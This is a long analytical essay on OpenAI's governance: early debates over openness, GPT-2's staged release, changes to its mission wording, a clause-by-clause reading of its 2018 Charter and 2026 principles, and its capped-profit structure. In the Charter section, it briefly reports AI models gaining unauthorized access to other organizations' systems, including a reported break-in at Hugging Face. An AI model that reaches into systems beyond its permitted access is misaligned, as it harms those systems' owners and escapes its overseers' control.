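
Levy asked them whether OpenAI would also be empowering a "Dr. Evil." Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity copes with bad people because most people are good and act together, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought it would be more dangerous to have a single dominant AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, with nothing to counteract it.

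Altman's answer works only if defending is about as easy as attacking. That may be true of propaganda, but it is much less likely for an engineered disease, which one person could release and millions of well-meaning people with good AI might not contain in time. He has since moved some way towards this view, writing in 2026 that models which make it easier to create a new pathogen would call for society-wide defences.

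Publishing a method also does not give everyone AI of equal strength. Brockman told a magazine's fact-checker in 2016 that AI agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities". But the best-equipped laboratories gain most from a published method, because they can run it on the most computers. In 2015, Google, the company the founders wanted to counterbalance, had one of those laboratories.

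In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a widely read post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected to openness less because of villains than because of careless developers. He argued that a team can build a powerful AI faster if it doesn't make sure the AI is safe, so a careless team will win any even race. He had hoped that the best researchers would join the careful side and give it a lead. But if the careful side publishes everything it learns, careless teams can download the work and skip the testing.

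Alexander also argued that the founders' plan fails whether AI advances slowly or quickly. If it advances slowly, governments have time to break up or regulate a company that is becoming too powerful, as they have with other monopolies. If it jumps from weak to superhuman within weeks, which he called a "hard takeoff", there is no time for many balanced AIs to emerge and people may not be able to control the first one, so openness would increase the danger without spreading power.

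The half of this argument about slow progress is the weaker one. A government may not want to restrain a company whose AI it relies on, and the government itself could become the dominant power the founders feared. So far, AI has advanced over years and at several companies at once, which is closer to the founders' picture than to Alexander's, though a sudden jump is still possible.

Others looked for a middle course. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute argued that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed very bad. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished between kinds of openness. He thought that sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, while sharing code and science would mostly help people in the short run but could later tighten the race until no developer could adopt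 a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. On this view, OpenAI could consistently publish its safety research and keep its most powerful models private, but not while also promising to make everything it developed available to everyone, as Altman had told Levy it would.

### What "open" meant inside OpenAI

Altman had never planned to release everything. In June 2015 he proposed to Musk that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". The plan was meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few, but five people would decide what was good for the world in unclear cases. They would have an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source.

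In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws adopted in January 2016 contain no such rule. The board could still have blocked a release under its general authority over the nonprofit's activities, but it was not required to review releases.

On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Musk the Slate Star Codex post and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever replied within the hour, accepting that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit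 from "the fruits of AI" once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

Sutskever added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI published part of the email in 2024 to show that Musk had understood the mission, it ended the quotation just before that remark, which gives a motive for openness unrelated to benefiting humanity. Bostrom described the same incentive later in 2016. Talented researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that hopes to hire them has a reason to be open, whatever its ideals. A laboratory no longer has that reason once it has hired the people it needs or can attract them with money.

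The email is good evidence that Musk knew openness might be temporary, but it doesn't show that donors, recruits or the public knew. Sutskever wrote it eight months before OpenAI told the IRS that sharing research was central to its mission. The founders did not keep their reservations entirely secret, though. When the fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach for now, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the reply, which also said that OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits" of its research.

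In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said that AI itself should be spread broadly and evenly. By then, however, it was promising to distribute AI's benefits instead, both in Brockman's answer and in the mission description in its first tax filing. A company can distribute benefits while keeping the technology to itself, for example by selling a cheap service or giving money away.

The founders also considered a stricter rule. Musk's 2024 legal complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*, quotes a March 2017 draft post in which OpenAI would share its research and techniques "unless there is evidence that doing so would harm humanity". Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to justify each decision to withhold something. Two years later, it withheld a model called GPT-2 because of harm it thought might happen.

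### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI had trained it on text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue with several plausible paragraphs.

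OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse. It described the decision as an experiment, in line with a warning in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less over time.

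Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others objected that they could not check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied how people might misuse it. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had published enough about its method for others to repeat the work, so withholding the model could delay its spread by only some months.

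When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but its partners had found that readers often thought the model's text was credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the fear of releasing GPT-2's parameters was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry". He is very likely right about GPT-2, because anyone has been able to download it since November 2019 and it has caused no known serious harm. OpenAI had identified the right kinds of misuse, but machine-written spam and fake articles became common only with better models.

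Altman also credited the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing increasingly capable systems step by step so that society can adapt to each. The last step for GPT-2 was a free download. In 2020, OpenAI instead sold access to its successor, GPT-3, through an online service. It said the income would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and a service made it easier to stop misuse. Only the last of these reasons came from the worry about GPT-2. OpenAI did not offer another language model for download until 2025, long after the fear that first led it to withhold models had passed.

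### How the mission changed in the tax filings

OpenAI revised its mission description five times over the same years. The table uses the wordings Willison collected. A charity files its return after the year it covers ends, so each wording dates from the following year at the earliest.

| Filing for | What OpenAI changed | What was happening at the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Original wording: benefit "humanity as a whole", no need for financial return, safe AI, benefits spread widely and evenly, plans and capabilities shared openly | It was a research nonprofit living on donations |
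| 2018 and 2019 | Dropped building AI "as part of a larger community" and sharing openly | In early 2019 it withheld GPT-2 and set up a for-profit company to attract investors |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" | It began selling access to GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Replaced advancing "digital intelligence" with building "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself | It opened its paid service to developers without a waiting list |
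| 2022 and 2023 | Added that its AI "safely" benefits humanity | It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon had a mass audience |
| 2024 | Cut everything except a new sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity | It released the filing in November 2025, weeks after restructuring |

The first and last changes removed the most. When OpenAI deleted the line on open sharing, it had already withheld GPT-2 or was about to, so the new description was more accurate than the old one. OpenAI had begun as a laboratory that would help the world build safe AI, but the 2021 edit, which is easier to overlook, described a company that would build and deploy the technology itself.

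OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return for longer than its circumstances justified. It had taken on investors in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computers it needed. GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as the first GPT model had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The same letter reports that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and that others had invested on condition that it change. OpenAI therefore needed to offer a financial return, even if it had no legal duty to produce one. It could argue that the phrase was still true, because it had told investors that the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

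Most of the criticism of the 2024 edit has been about safety. The edit removed the word "safely", which had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although all the filings before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reports that "safely" was in every earlier filing. Gioino also quotes Ebrahim's warning that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. OpenAI still refers to safety when it discusses the mission on its website.

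The same edit removed the aim of distributing AI's benefits widely and evenly, which matters more for the promise of shared benefit. The new sentence refers to "all of humanity" but does not specify how evenly the benefits should be spread. OpenAI could arguably satisfy it if everyone gained a little and the company's shareholders gained enormously, an outcome that would be hard to reconcile with the old wording.

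OpenAI says its goal has stayed the same while its methods have changed. Gioino quotes a statement in which the company says it "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". That statement, published in December 2024, is about OpenAI's turn towards investors in 2019, so it explains where the surviving sentence came from but not why the company cut the rest of the tax description in 2025. In its letter to California, OpenAI went further and wrote that the founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity", although none of the 2015 documents uses those words.

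OpenAI's case for continuity rests mainly on access. In the letter, it pointed to the more than 500 million people who were using ChatGPT by May 2025, many of them for free. This is a serious argument, because very few people could use a model's code or parameters, while anyone with a phone can type a question. But a researcher who has downloaded GPT-2 can keep, study and build on it whatever OpenAI does next. A ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI to keep the service running, and the company can change the price, the limits or the model at any time.

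## The OpenAI Charter of 2018, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with no investors. In fewer than 500 words, it explained how it would pursue its mission and promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with a rival to build AGI and support that rival instead. The clauses range from firm commitments to forecasts, which do not commit OpenAI to anything.

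That month Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the Charter to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) said it "commits our own organization to a set of principles" and hoped that other companies would find it easier to commit themselves publicly too. The four sets of principles he attached match those on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026 word for word.

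| Heading | What OpenAI promised | Its wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | To use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | "commit" | Having that influence and using it for a favoured group |
| | To avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | "commit" | Knowingly supplying such a use |
| | To minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | "will always diligently act" | Keeping a serious conflict it could have avoided |
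| Long-term safety | To do the research that makes AGI safe and get other developers to adopt it | "committed" | Dropping the research or hoarding the results |
| | To stop competing with, and help, a suitable project that gets close to AGI first | "commit", with details to follow | Competing on after accepting that the conditions held |
| Technical leadership | To be at the cutting edge, and lead in areas that fit its mission | "must be" and "strive" | Almost nothing, since a failed attempt is still striving |
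| Cooperative orientation | To cooperate with research and policy institutions | "will actively cooperate" | Refusing to work with them |
| | To provide public goods on the way to AGI | "committed" | Providing none |
| | To publish less research over time | "expect" | Nothing, because it is a forecast |

### Broadly distributed benefits

OpenAI can break its promise about AGI's deployment only once AGI exists and OpenAI has a say in how people use it. The Charter does not name anyone to decide when AGI has arrived. Whether it had arrived became a commercial question after Microsoft invested in 2019, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who traced the arrangement through OpenAI's public statements, found that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026. Not for Private Gain had pointed out after the October 2025 reorganization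 that Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI, so achieving AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to the technology.

The promise about concentrated power covers today's AI as well, so OpenAI could already have broken it. Whether it has depends largely on the word "unduly". On February 28, 2026, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). A critic could say that OpenAI was helping one government gain power over everyone else, and OpenAI could answer that an elected government is the proper body to hold military power. In a September update, Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract. That disclosure would at least show whether anyone with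 a duty to the mission had considered the question.

Outsiders can more easily check the Charter's promise to "minimize" conflicts of interest. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the reorganization. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for appointing a second director who is not on the company's board. Not for Private Gain noted that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. OpenAI needed investors and experienced directors, and some conflicts come with both. But it chose to have nearly the same people on both boards, which is hard to reconcile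 with its promise.

### A fiduciary duty to humanity

OpenAI wrote in the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This was close to legally accurate at the time, because OpenAI was then only a nonprofit. In the 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to its mission and its "public beneficiaries".

The sentence fits the for-profit company much less well. Before the reorganization, Futurism reported a warning from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who now works for Anthropic, that the company's directors "would have no such fiduciary duty". His warning still holds for decisions outside safety and security, which include most of the decisions that determine who benefits from AI, such as those on prices, free access and lobbying.

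The word "primary" implies that OpenAI has other duties too, and that its duty to humanity comes first if they conflict. But humanity's interests are deeply divided, because it includes people who will lose their jobs to AI, people whose illnesses it may cure and, arguably, people not yet born. Almost any decision OpenAI makes will serve some of them, so even a court willing to enforce the duty would struggle to find a breach unless the directors had plainly enriched themselves.

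Elon Musk relied on the sentence when he sued in 2024. According to ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit?* (2024), his claims included breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce some promises to avoid injustice. Musk could at least argue that OpenAI's founders had made promises to him personally and that he had given money because of those promises.

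Most people have no such link to the company. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company adopted more safety measures. He sued under state law, including the law on public nuisance and defective products, rather than under the Charter. The court dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because he lacked standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury that affects him "in a personal and individual way". Hunt feared for Hawaii's jobs, culture and democracy, but the judge found these harms speculative and no different for him than for any other resident. She also doubted that banning OpenAI's products would help while its competitors offered similar systems. She let him rewrite four of his five claims.

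The judge cited a 2024 case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which a California court told people suing over AI's risks to humanity that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". A claim based on the Charter would face the same obstacle, because the harm from neglecting humanity as a whole would be spread so widely that few people could show it was particularly theirs. The two attorneys general almost certainly don't have this problem, according to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*.

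### The promise to stop competing

Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to stop competing with another project and start assisting it, if that project:

- is "value-aligned";
- is "safety-conscious";
- comes close to building AGI;
- does so before OpenAI.

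OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". It said a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The reasoning behind this stop-and-assist clause is sound. Two careful laboratories in a close race will both be tempted to test less. If one stops competing, the other can slow down, and it may also gain researchers and computers. The clause doesn't apply to a careless leader, so OpenAI would be free to keep racing against one, and by its own logic it probably should.

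The condition "before we do" is ambiguous. It could mean that the rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far behind, or that the rival is likely to finish first even though both are close. The second meaning suits the clause's purpose better, because there is little race to prevent when one side is far behind. The first is much more convenient for OpenAI, because it would never have to step aside in a close contest.

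### Applying the clause to Anthropic

Anthropic is the obvious candidate in 2026. Former OpenAI staff founded it, including Clark, and its legal purpose is also to benefit humanity.

OpenAI has never said which values a project must hold to count as value-aligned. Anthropic qualifies if a commitment to broad benefit is enough, but may not if the project has to share OpenAI's politics. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Altman's view of AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states with Anthropic's harder line on AI chip exports, which it wants the United States to restrict more tightly. The companies also disagree about military work. OpenAI could argue that a company which sets its own limits on an elected government's use of AI doesn't share its belief in democratic control. Outsiders could find this unconvincing, but they couldn't refute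 it without a definition of "value-aligned".

Anthropic very likely meets the second condition, that the project be safety-conscious. It accepted the loss of government business rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Not for Private Gain, its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after Anthropic accidentally left them in an environment that wasn't isolated, but a project can be safety-conscious and still make mistakes. OpenAI would also be in a weak position to object, because its own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in what the coalition considers arguably the most serious of these incidents.

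How close a lab is to AGI has to be forecast. OpenAI has not published an estimate of Anthropic's chances of building AGI within two years, though a reasonable person could put them above 50%. OpenAI clearly doesn't regard AGI as remote, since *Built for broad benefit* announced its plan in June 2026 to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". It would be odd for OpenAI to believe that it is near AGI but that a competitor of similar standing is far from it.

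The case for stepping aside fails on the last condition, at least on the reading that suits OpenAI. As long as OpenAI considers itself level with Anthropic or ahead, it can say that nobody has come close to AGI before it has. On the other reading, the condition is met only if OpenAI thinks Anthropic will probably finish first. Its managers are unlikely to conclude this, and even less likely to announce it.

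### Who decides whether to step aside

OpenAI did not say in the Charter who would judge these conditions, so the decision falls to its own management and boards. If the decision counts as a matter of safety and security, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they make it. The clause appears under "Long-term safety", which is a good argument that it does. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what it thinks "safety and security" covers, and its lawyers could argue that helping a competitor is a business decision, which the directors would have to weigh against shareholders' returns.

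The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could enforce part of the promise by halting releases of OpenAI's models, but none of its published powers would let it order the company to lend Anthropic its researchers or computers. Anthropic would also have to accept the help, and an agreement between two leading companies to stop competing might well break antitrust law.

Some readers think the attorneys general have made the clause enforceable. *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the reorganization, describes the Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment, as something that "remains binding". Not for Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Delaware's wording is also slightly stronger than California's. California requires the company to publish the Charter, while the Delaware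 Department of Justice announced a condition that the company actually use the Charter's principles.

Not for Private Gain argues more convincingly that the clause does not legally bind the company. An attorney general could accuse OpenAI of ignoring the Charter altogether, but would find it very hard to prove that OpenAI had to stop competing on a particular date, because the company wrote the conditions loosely and kept the right to judge whether they had been met. California did not even secure advance notice of edits to the Charter, since its 21-day notice requirement covers only changes to the mission.

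OpenAI has also given no sign that it has prepared to carry out the promise. In September 2026 Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual public report that it was still committed to the clause and to describe any preparations. OpenAI would lose far more by stepping aside now than in 2018, when it was a research nonprofit with little to lose. It is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and buyers would be paying for a business that had promised to stop competing just as a rival came close to building its main product.

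The clause still helps somewhat to show what the mission means. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cites the Charter's line about helping others to succeed as evidence that OpenAI's competitive and financial goals come second to its charitable purpose. Together with the stop-and-assist clause, that line makes it hard for OpenAI's directors to claim that winning is the mission. An attorney general could use both passages against a board that treated winning and the mission as the same thing.

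### Technical leadership

OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is the Charter principle that is easiest to reconcile with running a business, since the best models also attract the most customers and investors.

There is a real argument for building frontier models. A laboratory can study the dangers of the most powerful models only if it has them. Governments are more likely to consult a company that builds such models, and other companies are more likely to copy its safety methods. Demis Hassabis made a similar case for keeping a say in Google's decisions. Frontier companies also attract people who want to influence how AI turns out. One of them, Carlsmith (2025), explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving an organization that funds AI safety work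 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it seems better for careful people to be among those who do.

But every laboratory can say this about itself. OpenAI's founders thought Google needed a more responsible rival. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic, which then built frontier models too. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic produced something like a race to build ever more powerful models. Each new laboratory may be more careful than the last and still leave everyone with less time for safety precautions.

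Much therefore depends on whether the others would have moved as fast without OpenAI, and they probably would not have. Google had large language models before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it had been slow to offer them to the public. Within five months of the launch, it had released a rival chatbot and announced the merger of its two AI laboratories. ChatGPT also gave hundreds of millions of people access to AI sooner. The launch therefore served OpenAI's promise to spread the benefits of AI, but it also intensified the race that OpenAI had worried about in the Charter.

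The Charter answers this objection by requiring OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, which it can do without being first. The stop-and-assist clause was also supposed to end the race before it became dangerous. But without a credible way to stop, the technical leadership clause gives OpenAI a reason to keep up with its rivals, however fast they go.

### Cooperative orientation

In the charter's last section, OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". It didn't specify how much it would provide, so publishing a few safety studies a year would probably keep the promise. It said that "today" these goods included most of its AI research, but this described its practice in 2018, which it expected to change.

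The Charter said OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, but did not mention protecting a lead over competitors. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. This did not strictly break the Charter, which had not ruled out withholding research for commercial reasons. But readers of the Charter would have expected OpenAI to publish whatever was safe to publish.

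In the same sentence, OpenAI said that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It has followed that part more closely, regularly publishing research on how it tests its models and how they fail.

### What Altman's 2026 principles changed

On April 26, 2026, the day before the trial of Musk's lawsuit opened, Altman published "Our principles" on OpenAI's website. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post is longer than the Charter and covers many of the same topics.

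| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity, with a definition of AGI | The same mission, with no definition |
| Success by others | Fulfils the mission if OpenAI's work helped | Not mentioned |
| Power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist its consolidation "in the hands of the few"; make key decisions democratically |
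| Duties | Fiduciary duty to humanity; fewer conflicts of interest | Not mentioned |
| Wealth | Nothing specific | "Universal prosperity", perhaps with new economic models from governments |
| Users | Nothing specific | Wide freedom, with more caution where the risks are uncertain |
| Safety | Do the research and get others to adopt it | Build safe systems, release them step by step, help society defend itself |
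| Rivals | Stop competing with, and assist, a suitable project | Expect periods of collaboration before going further |
| The frontier | Be at the cutting edge | Buy large amounts of computing power and make it cheaper |
| Research | Publish most of it now and less later | No promise to publish |
| Changes to the text | Nothing specific | Be transparent about when, how and why the principles change |

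Altman kept the Charter's mission and its opposition to concentrated power but dropped the fiduciary duty and the promise to step aside. His post uses the word AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from the long-term risks of AGI to questions that already trouble the public, such as who gains from automation.

The additions are broader than the old promises but mostly softer. OpenAI used "commit" or "committed" five times in the Charter, while Altman used "committed" once, about "doing our part to make the future better than the past". He wrote that OpenAI wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", but left it to governments to consider how people would share in the wealth. He promised no share of OpenAI's profits, whereas under the 2019 profit cap, returns above a limit were to go to the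 nonprofit. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes this section largely as a justification for OpenAI's huge spending on data centres.

The promise of democratic decisions could be the most valuable addition, because it concerns who controls AI as well as who can use it. Altman wrote that OpenAI needs to ensure that AI laboratories don't make the key decisions alone. He did not say which decisions he meant or how the public would make them. The Decoder points out that AI laboratories meanwhile spend millions on political lobbying. It also notes that Altman proposed access for everyone as the alternative to control by a few companies, but did not mention having many competing providers. Everyone could therefore have access to powerful AI and still depend on OpenAI to supply it.

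### A weaker promise or an honest update

Desmarais takes the new text to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor. On this reading, OpenAI replaced inconvenient commitments with goals that suit its business. The timing supports this reading, since by April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about as much as OpenAI, and the promise to help a rival looked more expensive than ever. Heise suggests that the new language on power may also be a response to political pressure and the threat of regulation.

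However, there is a good case for changing the Charter. In 2018 OpenAI could imagine one project pulling ahead and everyone else supporting it. That would also put AGI in the hands of a single organization, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's own warning about concentrated power. According to Desmarais, Altman had written on his blog earlier in April that AGI was like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that nobody should have the ring. If he is right, helping even a careful rival to win is the wrong remedy.

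The replacement covers some dangers that the Charter did not. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This could apply when no rival is close to AGI, or when the leading rival is careless. But Altman only states an expectation, without specifying what would trigger such a period or promising that OpenAI would stop.

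An honest update would also have told readers what had changed. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he did not mention the Charter or explain why the stop-and-assist clause was missing. OpenAI could reply that he did not replace the Charter, which it was still publishing four months later. If so, the clause still stands, and OpenAI should be able to say so. But OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda described the company's work as "guided by five core principles" and did not refer to the Charter. OpenAI has told two attorneys general that it follows one document and policymakers that it follows another. Until it explains how the two fit together, the 2026 text is better read as a weaker promise.

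OpenAI has since begun to argue for restraint by all the leading companies. In September, Altman said the companies needed to put egos and competition aside on safety, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On November 30, he and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

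Companies are more likely to accept a mutual limit than a promise to surrender to a rival, because none would have to give up its business. But in the same statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Some competition can do all of that while companies share safety rules, but a pact would have to slow the race itself, and any company or country that didn't join could keep going.

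## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit board, 2019 to 2023

In March 2019, eleven months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors. To protect its mission, it limited how much investors could earn, with any profit above the limit going to the nonprofit, and gave the nonprofit's board control of the company. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to let its largest investor's limit grow by 20% a year. That November the board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

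### Why OpenAI took investors

OpenAI had raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit, according to Not for Private Gain. When it announced the new company, OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and AI supercomputers over the following years. The most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than planned. Its founders had worried about this since 2017, according to a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*).

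Charities can accept gifts and borrow money, but they can't sell shares or use them to attract staff, both of which the new company could do. Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in July 2019, was more than seven times the total donors had given.

OpenAI needed this money only if its mission required it to build the most powerful models itself, and the Charter stated that it did. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, disagreed in her testimony in Musk's case in May 2026. She accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power but said this computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

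OpenAI called its new form a "capped-profit" company. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

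After creating the company, OpenAI moved all its employees into it, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The nonprofit kept the right to control the company and a claim on its future profits.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the money invested. In the first round the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $2 billion.

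A cap of 100 times their investment is very high, and OpenAI justified it by the risk that early investors were taking. It also expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. The cap would therefore have left much for everyone else only if OpenAI was extremely successful, because investors would have received most of any smaller profit.

OpenAI said it expected to agree lower multiples in later rounds, and its deals with Microsoft, as the judge described them, bear this out.

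| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Cap on returns | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), these caps together came to $92 billion on $13 billion invested, the return Microsoft was aiming for in early 2023. When Musk's lawyer suggested at the trial that this was a good deal, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him to write down "zero" or "negative" as well, since Microsoft could have lost everything. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also reports Nadella's point that Microsoft had spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion.

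An OpenAI witness testified that the profit caps totaled "north of $250 billion" and that investors had to receive this amount before the nonprofit shared in what was left. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, put the total under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion. That included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit itself, in return for intellectual property that the parties had valued at $60.8 million.

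By Schizer's figures, if the caps had not been raised, the nonprofit would have received about 2% of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out and everything after that, or about $731 billion of a $1 trillion payout. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. This comparison leaves out the nonprofit's claim to everything above the caps, by far the most valuable thing it had been promised. But that claim could turn out to be worth nothing, and it lost value whenever OpenAI raised an investor's cap.

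### A cap that grew by 20% a year

The profit cap on Microsoft's $10 billion investment started at $60 billion, six times the investment, and was due to grow in compounding increases of 20%. It would reach $149 billion after five increases and $372 billion, or 37 times the investment, after ten.

Luciano-Adams reports that the increase applied to Microsoft's whole $92 billion, which would have grown to $570 billion after ten increases, but the judge tied it only to the $60 billion. The 2023 investment did not remove the caps, although some accounts of the trial, including Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), say it did. A cap that grows this fast would eventually have had much the same effect as no cap.

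For example, if the $1 billion cap on the $10 million stake had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $2.986 billion after six increases. The nonprofit would then get $14 million of the $3 billion that the stake earned, instead of $2 billion.

There is a reasonable case for letting the cap grow somewhat. Investors would rather have a dollar today than in ten years, so a fixed cap becomes less generous the longer they wait, and they might push OpenAI to make money sooner. But 20% a year is a lot. At a 10% discount rate, a common assumption for software companies at the time, $372 billion in ten years is worth about $143 billion today, still more than twice the original cap. Investors in risky start-ups often demand returns of 20% or more, but they rarely get them for decades, and a cap growing at that rate will eventually overtake any stake that grows more slowly.

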